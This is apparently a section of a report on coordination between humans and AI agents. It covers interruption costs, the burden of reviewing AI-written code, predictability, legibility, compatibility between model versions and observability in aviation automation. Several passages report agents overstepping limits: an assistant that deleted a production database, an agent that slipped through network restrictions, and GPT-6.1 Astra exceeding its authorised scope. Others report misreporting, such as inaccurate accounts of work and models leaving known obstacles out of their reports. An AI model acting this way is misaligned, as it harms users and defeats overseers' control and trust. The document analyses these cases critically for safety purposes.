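| Situation | Cost of a wrong deletion | Cost of an interruption | Delete | Ask | Leave | Best choice |
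|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary working day | 60 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 9 | Ask |
| The folder has a backup | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 9 | Delete |
| The user is presenting to a client | 60 | 20 | 6 | 20 | 9 | Delete |
| She is presenting, and the results took ten hours to produce | 600 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 9 | Leave |

The choice also depends on how likely the agent thinks it is that she wants the folder deleted. On the ordinary working day, it should leave the folder alone if that probability is below 40%, ask if it is between 40% and about 93%, and delete the folder if it is higher. If she loses 20 minutes to an interruption, asking is never the best choice, and the agent should leave the folder alone below about 86% and delete it above that.

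Many users would object to the third row, where the agent deletes their work because they are busy. Counting a wrong deletion as an hour of lost time leaves out the annoyance and the loss of trust. If the user would consider a wrong deletion as bad as losing more than 90 minutes, the agent should leave the folder alone.

The rule also depends on a realistic estimate of what the user wants. If the true chance that the user wants the folder deleted is 50% rather than 90%, deleting it on the ordinary day loses an expected 30 minutes instead of 6. The agents in Ambig-SWE had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones, so they might well make this kind of mistake.

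An agent often has better options than the three in the example. It could leave the folder for now and ask about it in its final report, when the user might need only a minute to answer. But to time a question well, the agent needs some idea of what the user is doing. Flight controllers at Johnson Space Center listen to a colleague's voice channel before speaking to them. Klein and colleagues report that this reduced unnecessary interruptions and helped the controllers judge whether their news was urgent enough to interrupt.

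### Who does the extra work

Tambe counted costs and benefits to the team as a whole, which is reasonable when every member is a program. With people on the team, it also matters whose time coordination takes. The folder example includes only the user's minutes and treats the agent's time as free. An hour of computing costs money, but it does not tire anyone or take them away from other work.

The last of the ten challenges is for every team member to help keep coordination costs down. Klein and colleagues give agents more of this responsibility, holding that they must actively adapt to their operators' needs instead of making the operators adapt to them, and that a well-designed interface is only part of this. A person who works with a machine already does more than an equal share of the coordinating, and a design that makes her learn how the agent behaves adds to that work.

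Automation often shifts effort from doing a task to monitoring it, as when a five-year-old helps with the dishes. In another of Klein and colleagues' examples, a physician gauging the effect of an anaesthetic may have to watch a computer monitor for 30 seconds after the patient's first reaction becomes measurable, and use a workaround to display the critical readings. This information used to be easy to find. They also mention that email receipts take both the sender and the recipient five or ten seconds per message.

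These examples show where the new work comes from but not whether people end up worse off. Thirty seconds at a monitor may be worthwhile if the monitor catches problems that the physician would have missed. Klein and colleagues do not compare the total effort before and after.

An agent may save one person effort but create work for someone else. A programmer who uses an agent can finish more work in a day, but a colleague may then have to check it.

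### Reviewing what agents produce

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied this at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a shared program, and colleagues usually review it before it is merged.

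The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests made by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, they compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI tools. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed.

Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. attribute an increase of about 46% to the developers' own use of AI, and the total rise also includes a company-wide upward trend. The size of the AI effect is uncertain, because two methods that compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI gave much smaller estimates, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

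The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by turning to automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
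| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before, so most of the extra load was silent approvals. A silent approval is weak evidence that the reviewer understood the change, although a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say. Reviewers may also comment less because an automated reviewer has already pointed out the small problems.

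Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. He et al. interpret this as more work for reviewers rather than more rework for authors. The results are correlational, and the labelled changes may have been harder in ways the researchers could not measure.

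The company's target measured the authors' gains but not the effect on reviewers. He et al. also cite research finding that the additional output from AI leaves maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

The researchers have so far found no harm to the company from the lighter review. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the researchers looked for such follow-up work only within 7 or 14 days, and their measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. Harm could still appear later, as it did for Tambe's reckless transport team, which did well until its partners arrived late.

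The study covers one company, which gave its developers unlimited AI budgets and had many new projects, so its gains in output are probably close to the most that other companies could expect. The review figures describe a trend at that company, but there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without AI. The figures also count pull requests, not the hours reviewers spent.

A similar imbalance may be developing in academic publishing. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a whole reviewing cycle. The position paper offers no measurements, but it identifies a burden on reviewers that submission counts would miss. Reviewers used to treat clear prose and thorough description as signs of careful work. Both now take little effort to produce, so reviewers must look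 for other evidence, and Kostakos proposes that they mostly ignore the writing.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. Companies should also decide in advance which changes can go in without human review. Tambe's rule suggests that a person should read a change when the chance of an undetected mistake, multiplied by the damage it would do, exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time.

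## Making an agent's behaviour predictable

To focus on the riskiest changes, a reviewer needs some idea of where an agent is likely to go wrong. If its mistakes cluster in a few familiar places, she can check those and skim the rest. Otherwise, she has to read everything or accept the risk of missing a mistake.

### What a partner needs to anticipate

Partners should be predictable to one another because each plans around what the other will do. What each partner needs to predict depends on their role in the work. The table gives examples for an agent changing a website's code.

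| What to anticipate | Example | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | The agent will edit the login page and leave the payment code alone. | A colleague who is working on the payment code |
| Duration | It will finish in about 20 minutes. | The user, who has to decide whether to wait |
| Limits of competence | It handles page layout well but often gets time zones wrong. | The reviewer |
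| Response to a change | If the specification changes, it will redo the affected part and keep the rest. | Whoever gives the new instruction |

How predictable a behaviour is can depend on who is observing it. People often predict what a colleague will do by asking what they themselves would do in the same position. Klein and colleagues consider this shortcut reasonable between people but say it seldom works with machines. Users may still be tempted to rely on it with a language-model agent because the agent writes much as a person does.

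Predicting an agent also requires knowing how it interprets what it sees. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) simulated four agents finding their way through a maze. A black square meant the same thing to all of them, so an agent that saw a partner on one could predict its movement. A red square held something to collect for one kind of agent but was a trap for others. An agent therefore had to know its partner's role to predict what the partner would do there.

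Baber and colleagues define predictability as the probability that an agent will complete a function successfully. Klein and colleagues use the word more broadly. An agent that always succeeds can still surprise its partners by how it does the work, and partners can easily plan around an agent that always fails at a certain job.

### The conflict with adaptability

The "Ten Challenges" paper points out that making agents more adaptable might also make them less predictable. Suppose an email assistant starts archiving newsletters for a user because she archives most of them unread. One day it archives an invitation that looks like a newsletter. She now has to check the archive herself, and she may give up habits she had built around the assistant. Klein and his co-authors expected this reaction, arguing that the more a system takes the initiative in adapting to its operator, the more reluctant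 the operator may be to adapt in return.

They accepted that agents need some freedom to handle situations that ordinary software can't. But agents often can't detect the limits of their own competence, and people can't easily see how a complex agent works. Some researchers hoped machines could help by sensing an operator's mental state from physiological signals and adjusting to it. Woods and the aviation researcher Charles Billings doubted this would be worthwhile, and the 2005 chapter adds that such adjustments would make the machine harder to predict.

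Neither text measures how serious the conflict is, which depends on what the partner needs to predict. A taxi driver who changes route to avoid traffic makes her turns less predictable but her arrival time more predictable. That suits a passenger, but not Bob if he is following in his own car. It also matters whether the partner can see the reason for a change. If Alice swerves around a fallen tree, Bob can see the tree too, but if she leaves the main road because of something she heard on the radio, he cannot anticipate it.

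### Rules enforced from outside

Klein and colleagues recommend policies as one way to make an agent's behaviour more predictable. A policy is a rule about what an agent may do, and software outside the agent enforces it. For example, a company might let an agent read every file in a project but write to only one folder, and block any payment over £50 until a person approves it.

Policies that limit an agent's behaviour reportedly have three advantages. People can set the limits according to how competent they judge the agent to be. A faulty or malicious agent can't exempt itself, because enforcement doesn't depend on its cooperation. People can also change the limits immediately, without rewriting the agent.

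Instructing an agent not to take an action gives weaker protection than denying it permission to take that action. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) mentions an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. If the assistant's account had lacked permission to delete the database, the assistant could not have done so, regardless of its instructions.

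Policies make an agent more predictable only in the respects they cover. The company in the example knows that the agent will not write outside its folder, but not which files in the folder it will change, in what order or how well. A policy also does not determine whether a blocked agent will stop, ask for permission or look for another way to get the same result.

That other route may exist, because the people who write a policy can leave gaps in it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes an agent that slipped through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions during training. The company stopped that training run and paused similar work. It later resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A complete ban is easier to predict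 and enforce than a filter, but it rules out any task that requires the internet.

Some systems adjust an agent's policies automatically as circumstances change. This can spare people from approving every exception, but it brings back the conflict between predictability and adaptability, because the user has to predict the software that sets the limits as well as the agent that works within them.

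### Predictable and legible motion

So far, the partner has known the agent's goal, but often she has to work it out from the agent's actions. The roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished these two situations in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013). A motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and correctly from the motion.

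Their formulas assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. C is the cost she attaches to a path, such as its length. When she knows the goal, the predictability of a path is proportional to:

exp(−C(path))

The most predictable path is therefore the one with the lowest cost.

When she does not know the goal, she compares the possible goals as the robot moves. After it has travelled from its start S to a point Q, the probability she gives to goal G is proportional to:

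P(G) × exp(−C(path from S to Q) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was beforehand, and V(X, G) is the lowest cost of reaching G from X. She compares the cost of reaching G via the robot's path so far with the cost of going there directly. The less extra cost the path adds, the more probable G becomes.

Legibility is the average probability that she gives to the true goal over the whole motion. Dragan and colleagues give earlier moments more weight, because an early correct guess is more useful:

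Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

Here t is the time since the motion began and T is its total duration.

Suppose that a robot's hand is 40 centimetres from a shelf holding two cups, one 10 centimetres to the left of the point directly ahead and the other 10 centimetres to the right. The robot's goal is the right-hand cup. A person watching thinks the two cups are equally likely to be the goal. The cost of a path is its length in units of 10 centimetres.

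The robot could reach straight for the cup. It could also move diagonally to a point 20 centimetres ahead and 20 centimetres to the right, then turn towards the cup. Both cups are equally far from the start, so most of the formula cancels out. At any point, the probability of the right-hand cup is:

1 / (1 + exp(distance to right cup − distance to left cup))

Halfway along the straight path, the hand is 2.06 units from the right cup and 2.50 from the left, so the probability for the right cup is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.44)), or about 61%. The table compares the two paths, using three points to approximate the legibility score, weighted 3, 2 and 1 in line with f(t).

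| | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | 41 cm | 51 cm |
| Predictability, relative to the straight path | 1 | 0.39 |
| Probability of the right cup a quarter of the way along | 54% | 63% |
| Halfway | 61% | 77% |
| Three-quarters of the way | 73% | 82% |
| Approximate legibility | 0.59 | 0.71 |

An observer who knew the goal would least expect the bent path, but if she doesn't know it, the bend helps her work out sooner which cup the robot will take. The exact figures depend on the unit of cost, which sets how strongly she expects the robot to be efficient. If she already knows which cup it will take, the bend gives her no new information and may confuse her.

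Dragan, Bauman, Forlizzi and Srinivasa compared legible, predictable and functional robot motion in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015). Functional motion only had to reach the goal without hitting anything. People filled tea orders with a robot and had to work out what it was reaching for so that they could do their own part. Legible motion led to more fluent collaboration than predictable motion. Functional motion could harm coordination, which made the pair less efficient and lowered people's opinion of working with the robot.

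The result favours legible motion in a task where people had to infer the goal. A partner who already knows the plan can benefit more from efficient movement, so the result does not show that robots should always exaggerate their movements. The formulas also require a short list of possible goals and a score for each path, which an agent handling open-ended requests lacks. The idea still applies to such agents. For example, a programming agent that starts by running one failing test shows which fault it is working on before it changes any code.

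### Updates that break what users have learned

People also learn to predict a machine by working with it, and a new version can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will return to hospital. The program is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this, so she may keep trusting its predictions for them.

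Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score:

C(old, new) = number of cases that both versions get right / number of cases that the old version gets right

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors, and a score of 0 means the new version fails on every case the old one got right.

Researchers tested the effect of updates in a web game. Online workers had to decide whether objects were defective, with advice from a program called Marvin that was at first right 80% of the time. A worker could accept the advice, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or use a perfect method that earned nothing. The researchers assigned the correct labels at random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves and could do well only by learning where Marvin went wrong, for instance on blue squares.

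After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some workers received an update that introduced no new errors, and they did better than they would have without it. Others received one that did introduce new errors, and they did worse than they would have with the old version, even though Marvin was now more accurate, because they had to relearn its weaknesses.

The game's payments show how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 objects and Marvin is initially wrong about the 20 that are blue squares. A worker who has learned this accepts Marvin's advice on the other 80. The figures below are invented, apart from the payments and the two accuracy rates.

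| | Before the update | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Where Marvin errs | All 20 blue squares | 15 of the blue squares | 15 red circles |
| Compatibility score | n/a | 80/80 = 1 | 65/80 = 0.81 |
| Earnings if the worker keeps the old habit | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.20 |
| Earnings once the worker has learned the new errors | n/a | $3.40 | $3.40 |

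With the incompatible update, the worker accepts 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, and the losses cancel nearly all the gains. Even an update with a compatibility score of 0.81 can therefore do serious damage when each error causes a large loss. The harm lasts only until the worker learns the new pattern, but another update could cause it again. The workers also saw the result of every decision immediately, while a doctor may wait weeks to find out that a prediction was wrong.

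Developers can't assume that a better model will be compatible with the old one. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. They used 200 examples for each old version and 5,000 for each new one. The new versions were consistently better, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. An old version trained on so few examples probably got some cases right by luck, so ordinary updates may be less disruptive.

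Their remedy changes how the new version learns. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce a loss, L, which measures its errors. They add a penalty, D, that counts the loss again on cases the old version got right:

New loss = L + λ × D

A larger λ penalises new errors more heavily. In tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point each further gain reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by tailoring the update to each user, because users may rely on the program for different cases. The benefit varied widely between users, and some versions of the method left some users worse off.

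Companies now replace language models every few months and usually report how much the error rate has fallen. For example, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) gives results for a model OpenAI released in October. On OpenAI's own prompts designed to cause errors, GPT-6.1 Terra was wrong 16.7% of the time at its low reasoning setting, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

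If both models answered the same prompts, the compatibility score could be anywhere from 0.64, if the old model had made none of the new model's errors, to 1, if it had made all of them. Most users would welcome such a large improvement either way, but someone who had learned when to trust the old model would need to know whether the remaining errors were new.

### Running the same task again

A language-model agent may also behave differently when it repeats a task, even without an update in between. Rabanser and colleagues measured this for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times, using two sets of tasks. The 165 tasks in GAIA require web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other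 24 contained errors.

To calculate what they call outcome consistency, they take the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, p, and average this over all the tasks:

Outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 for that task. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that approves the same refund request in three out of five attempts. Its p is 0.6, so it scores only 0.04.

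Another measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. It differs from the more familiar pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose agent A always succeeds at six of ten tasks and always fails at the other four, while agent B has a 60% chance of succeeding at each of the ten.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
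| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency over very many runs | 1 | 0.04 |

Agent B scores higher on pass@5, which is a fair measure if someone will check five attempts and keep the best. Agent A is better for unattended work because its user can learn which six tasks to give it. With only five runs of each task, chance would raise B's consistency score to about 0.23 on average, so tests with few runs can overstate an erratic agent's consistency.

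Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models. Agents often solved a task on some runs and failed it on others. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved slightly on GAIA and moderately on τ-bench. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the conflict that Klein and his co-authors described.

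They also found that agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but carried them out in a different order. A colleague could therefore guess that an agent would read files, edit them and run tests, but not which it would do next. The amount of computing used for the same task varied considerably, especially on GAIA, which makes it harder to predict how long an agent will take or what it will cost.

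To test whether agents could judge the limits of their competence, the researchers asked them after each task how confident they were in the result, then checked the answers for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is good if an agent succeeds in about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is good if it reports more confidence in its successes than in its failures. An agent that reports 70% confidence in everything and succeeds 70% of the time has perfect calibration but doesn't help its user decide which results to check.

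Calibration has improved in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination has not improved noticeably on GAIA and has worsened in some of the newest models. On τ-bench it has generally improved, but for most models, setting aside the results they were least confident in worked no better than choosing results at random. A reviewer who relied on these confidence ratings to decide what to read would often choose badly.

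The wording of a request can also affect the outcome. Some agents did noticeably worse when researchers rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning, though most coped well with technical faults such as a tool that failed to respond. Users may therefore have to learn which phrasings work, and the next update could change which ones do.

The study is a limited guide to current agents because it covers only two sets of tasks, with one setup for each, and does not include GPT-6 Astra or later models. The researchers also removed one source of randomness where they could, so agents may vary more in ordinary use. Failures are likely to continue as people give agents harder work, even though the newest models fail less often on many tests, so it will still matter whether users can tell where to expect them.

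Consistency is also more useful in some jobs than in others. Someone asking for birthday party ideas may want different answers each time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that users leave out measures that do not suit their purpose, and that the standard should be higher for agents that act without review. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may make a good assistant, but it would be unacceptable where nobody checks the result.

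### GPT-6.1 Astra and authorised scope

Users also need to predict how far an agent will go to finish a job. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests, it also gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

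Digital Trends, drawing on a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, says the model was also less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. But it could carry on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools or services when this might be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

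An agent's adaptability can conflict with its predictability. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a customer database, and the agent finds that it lacks the password. An agent that stops there is easy to predict but leaves the work undone. A more persistent agent might look for the password in a colleague's files or find another way into the database. The user probably didn't expect either workaround, and she would have forbidden both if she had thought of them.

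Persistence and respect for limits do not always conflict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when it faces a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its released products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, never did. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and a 0% result in one test does not mean that users will never see the behaviour.

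OpenAI also found that GPT-6.1 Terra stayed within its scope better than its predecessor and was more likely to be honest about its limitations and anything that blocked its work, according to Help Net Security. The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra therefore did not extend to every model in the series.

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend), but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A user who receives such a report may expect the next similar job to go smoothly, and give the agent less time or supervision than it needs.

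## Making an agent's state and intentions visible

An agent's observability is the degree to which its teammates can see and interpret the relevant parts of its state, intentions and knowledge. If an agent is observable enough, its user can see the obstacles it meets even when its report leaves them out. A robot can reveal its goal through legible movement, but an autopilot or a programming agent has no arm to watch, so its partners learn what it is doing from what its designers chose to display, or from the results.

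### Three meanings of observability

In control theory, a system is observable if someone who records its outputs for a while can work out its complete internal state. Suppose the state x of a linear system changes according to dx/dt = Ax, and its output is y = Cx. The system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, the number of state variables.

Alice's car makes a simple example. If she drives along a straight road at constant speed, her state has two variables, position and speed.

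- If Bob receives her position at every moment, he can calculate her speed. Here C = [1 0] and CA = [0 1], so the rank is 2 and the system is observable.
- If he receives only her speed, he can calculate how far she has driven but not where she started, so he never learns where she is. Here C = [0 1] and CA = [0 0], so the rank is 1 and the system is not observable.

The test shows what an observer could work out given enough time, but Bob has to do this while driving. A stream of coordinates ten times a second would satisfy a control engineer but be nearly useless to Bob, who can learn what he needs from one glance at Alice's indicator.

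Software engineers call a program observable if its logs, measurements and traces let them work out why it behaved as it did. These engineers know the program well, and they often consult the records after something has gone wrong. An engineer may learn from a log on Tuesday why an agent deleted a file on Monday, but that explanation comes too late for a colleague who needed the file on Monday.

Teammates need to understand an agent quickly during the work, usually while they are busy with something else. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) therefore define observability by the mental work needed to extract meaning from the available data. They distinguish it from data availability, which requires only that the data exist somewhere in some form. Their evidence came from simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with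 pilots, instructors and designers.

### Data and meaning

Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue in *How to make automated systems team players* that designers must make an automated agent observable and directable from the beginning for it to become a team player. Users must be able to see what the agent is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process.

Suppose a display correctly shows that an autopilot is descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the aircraft has 9,000 feet to lose. The aircraft will arrive at the right height if the runway is six minutes away, but 3,000 feet too high if it is four minutes away. The pilot can work this out from the separate readings, but a display that drew the descent against the runway would make the calculation unnecessary. Similarly, a programming agent may report that 18 of 20 tests pass, but this result is more serious if the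 other two check whether customers are charged correctly.

Woods and Sarter's main example of poor observability is the flight mode annunciations, short labels on the main flight display that name the automation's current modes. Pilots can see these labels but have trouble keeping track of changes in them. One pilot said that changes could always sneak in unless you stared at the display. Woods and Sarter report that telling pilots to look more closely or to call out each change generally doesn't work, and they doubt that small adjustments to the labels would help much.

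Losing track of a mode can be fatal. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) describes the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew meant to set a descent path of about three degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where their entry set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. At an approach speed of 150 knots, a three-degree path loses about 800 feet per minute, so they had commanded a descent roughly four times as steep as intended. The aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway.

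A mode error requires both a person who loses track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input depending on the mode. Woods and Sarter therefore reject the choice between blaming the pilot and the automation. They also reject blaming the designer instead, because each accident has several causes, none sufficient by itself.

Woods and Sarter's critical test of observability is whether a display helps people notice more than they were specifically looking for or expecting. In an ordinary usability test, a researcher might ask a programmer whether an agent has changed the payment code, and the programmer could find the answer by searching the list of edited files. The observability test is stricter because the display passes only if the programmer would have noticed the change without being asked.

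### A runway change

An agent can also change the plan without making the change noticeable. A document from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes an arrival on which A320 crews had to cross a point at exactly 6,000 feet and 230 knots. The flight management computer's default allowed any altitude from 6,000 feet up and set no speed limit, so crews had to enter both limits by hand. If air traffic control then assigned a different runway and the crew entered it, the computer deleted those limits, and the crew had to enter them again during one of the busiest parts of the flight.

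In 2000, Nadine Sarter and David Woods published *Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent*, a simulator study of 18 A320 pilots. During a runway change, the automation deleted altitude limits without drawing the pilots' attention to it. Four pilots never noticed, and 12 of the other 14 noticed too late to recover.

Although 78% of the 18 pilots noticed the problem, only 2 (11%) noticed it in time to correct it. The 78% figure alone would make the display seem much better, but observability depends on when people notice a problem as well as whether they do.

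There may be a good reason to delete the limits, since an altitude that is right for one runway can be wrong for another. But the pilots had asked only for a new runway. They thought the computer still had their limits, and its acceptance of the new runway seemed to confirm this. The same mistaken inference causes the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown between people.

Crews generally discover such misunderstandings from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, as Woods and Sarter had found in their earlier work. The aircraft flies past the point where it should have begun to descend, or passes through an altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover. They found the risk of an automation surprise greatest when three conditions coincide:

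- The automation does something that nobody has just told it to do.
- The users have gaps in their understanding of how it works.
- It gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

The runway change meets all three conditions if a pilot doesn't know about the deletion. Training could correct the second condition, but training managers told Woods and Sarter that they didn't have enough time to teach new systems. Some taught only a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. Pilots may also know a rule but fail to recall it when they need it, especially if they seldom use it. Olson calls this problem inert knowledge.

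The study had few pilots, and researchers design these scenarios to expose problems, so it can't show how often crews miss such changes in ordinary flying. Woods and Sarter write that simulator studies reveal a variety of coordination problems between crews and automation, that the same problems occasionally appear in airline service with no serious result, and that they contribute to a small number of near misses and accidents. Few end badly partly because pilots have learned to cope with the automation's weaknesses, for example by avoiding certain features. A good safety record is therefore weak evidence that the automation is easy to understand.

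Woods and Sarter recommend three properties for better displays. The table applies them to the runway change, with invented examples.

| Property | What the display does | After the runway change |
|---|---|---|
| Transition-oriented | It marks events and changes as well as the current setting. | A message lists the deleted limits until the crew has dealt with them. |
| Future-oriented | It shows what should happen next, and when. | A side view shows how high the aircraft will now be at the point with the 6,000-foot limit. |
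| Pattern-based | It lets people spot something abnormal at a glance. | The predicted path visibly misses a gate drawn at the old limit. |

The moving map that pilots use to follow their route over the ground already has these properties, and Woods and Sarter present it as a model. They expected a vertical equivalent to be much harder to design because it has to represent three spatial dimensions and time.

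### Compensation that hides a problem

Automation can hide a problem by compensating for it. If ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft's wings, one wing produces less lift than the other. The autopilot corrects for the difference, so the aircraft stays level and the crew may see nothing wrong. As the ice thickens, the correction grows until it nears the autopilot's limit. The crew may then take over too late, or find that the aircraft handles far worse than they expected. An engine that gradually loses power can cause the same problem.

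Woods and Sarter compare this with a well-coordinated human crew. In such a crew, a pilot working harder and harder to keep the wings level would mention it, or the captain would see the effort and ask. People do not always share this information either. The first officer in the fuel-leak simulation never told his captain how badly the aircraft was handling.

Language-model agents can compensate in similar ways. Suppose a company asks an agent for a sales summary every morning. When the database is down one day, the agent uses yesterday's figures, and the summary looks the same as usual. If the database stays down for a week, the manager may make decisions from increasingly outdated figures before anyone notices the fault. The workaround may have been the right choice on the first day, as long as the agent disclosed it.

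According to Woods and Sarter, displays need to show when automation is having trouble with a situation, taking extreme action, approaching its limits, or competing with someone else for control.

Olson describes such a competition at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. The copilot of an Airbus A300-600 accidentally engaged the mode that makes the aircraft climb away from an abandoned landing. The pilots continued the landing, using the elevator to control pitch, while the automation used the pitch trim to make the aircraft climb. The pilots couldn't tell that the trim was causing their difficulty. The aircraft pitched up until it was nearly vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

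A clear display of the conflict might have helped the pilots of the A300, but they also needed a way to end it. The autopilot's design at the time did not let them override it by pushing on the control stick. Woods and Sarter warn that people who can see into an agent's reasoning but can't redirect it can say what is wrong with its solution, but can respond only by taking over completely. They might have to do this while the situation is getting worse, without the automation's help.

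### When to sound an alarm

Designers often try to reveal hidden trouble with an alarm that sounds when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Woods and Sarter object that these thresholds are often so low that the alarm sounds too early, or so high that it sounds too late.

This example uses invented figures for an autopilot's correction, measured as a percentage of the most it can apply. In turbulence, the correction jumps to 60% for a few seconds several times an hour. In icing, it starts at 10% and rises by three percentage points a minute, reaching the limit after 30 minutes.

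| Signal | In turbulence | In icing |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 50% | Several false alarms an hour | Sounds about 17 minutes before the limit |
| Alarm at 90% | No false alarms | Sounds about 3 minutes before the limit |
| Message after ten minutes of steady increase | No message | Appears 20 minutes before the limit |

No threshold in this example avoids the false alarms and also gives more than about 13 minutes' warning of the icing. The message can do better because it depends on the trend. If u is the current correction and r is its rise per minute, the time left is:

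(100 − u) / r

After ten minutes of icing, u is 40 and r is 3, so the crew has 20 minutes left. A quiet message could give them this estimate, a more prominent one could follow with ten minutes left, and an alarm could sound with three left. The crew would still need an immediate alarm for a sudden failure, because there would be no time to establish a trend. Woods and Sarter ask for feedback that escalates gradually or in stages, instead of a single alarm.

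A signal that is always on, by contrast, gives too much information. A sound that plays whenever the autopilot adjusts the trim alerts the crew to every ordinary correction, when they need to know only about the unusual ones. Woods and Sarter also mention voice alerts that play at the wrong time, frequent false alarms, and loud warnings that distract a crew from a more serious problem.

Designers must decide how strongly a signal should attract attention, when it should appear in relation to other work, and how much detail it should give. These decisions depend on what else is competing for the crew's attention, so Woods and Sarter advise against adding a new alarm for each problem. Each alarm may be sensible by itself, but together they make it harder to find the one that matters. The "Ten Challenges" paper says agents should help manage attention for the same reason.

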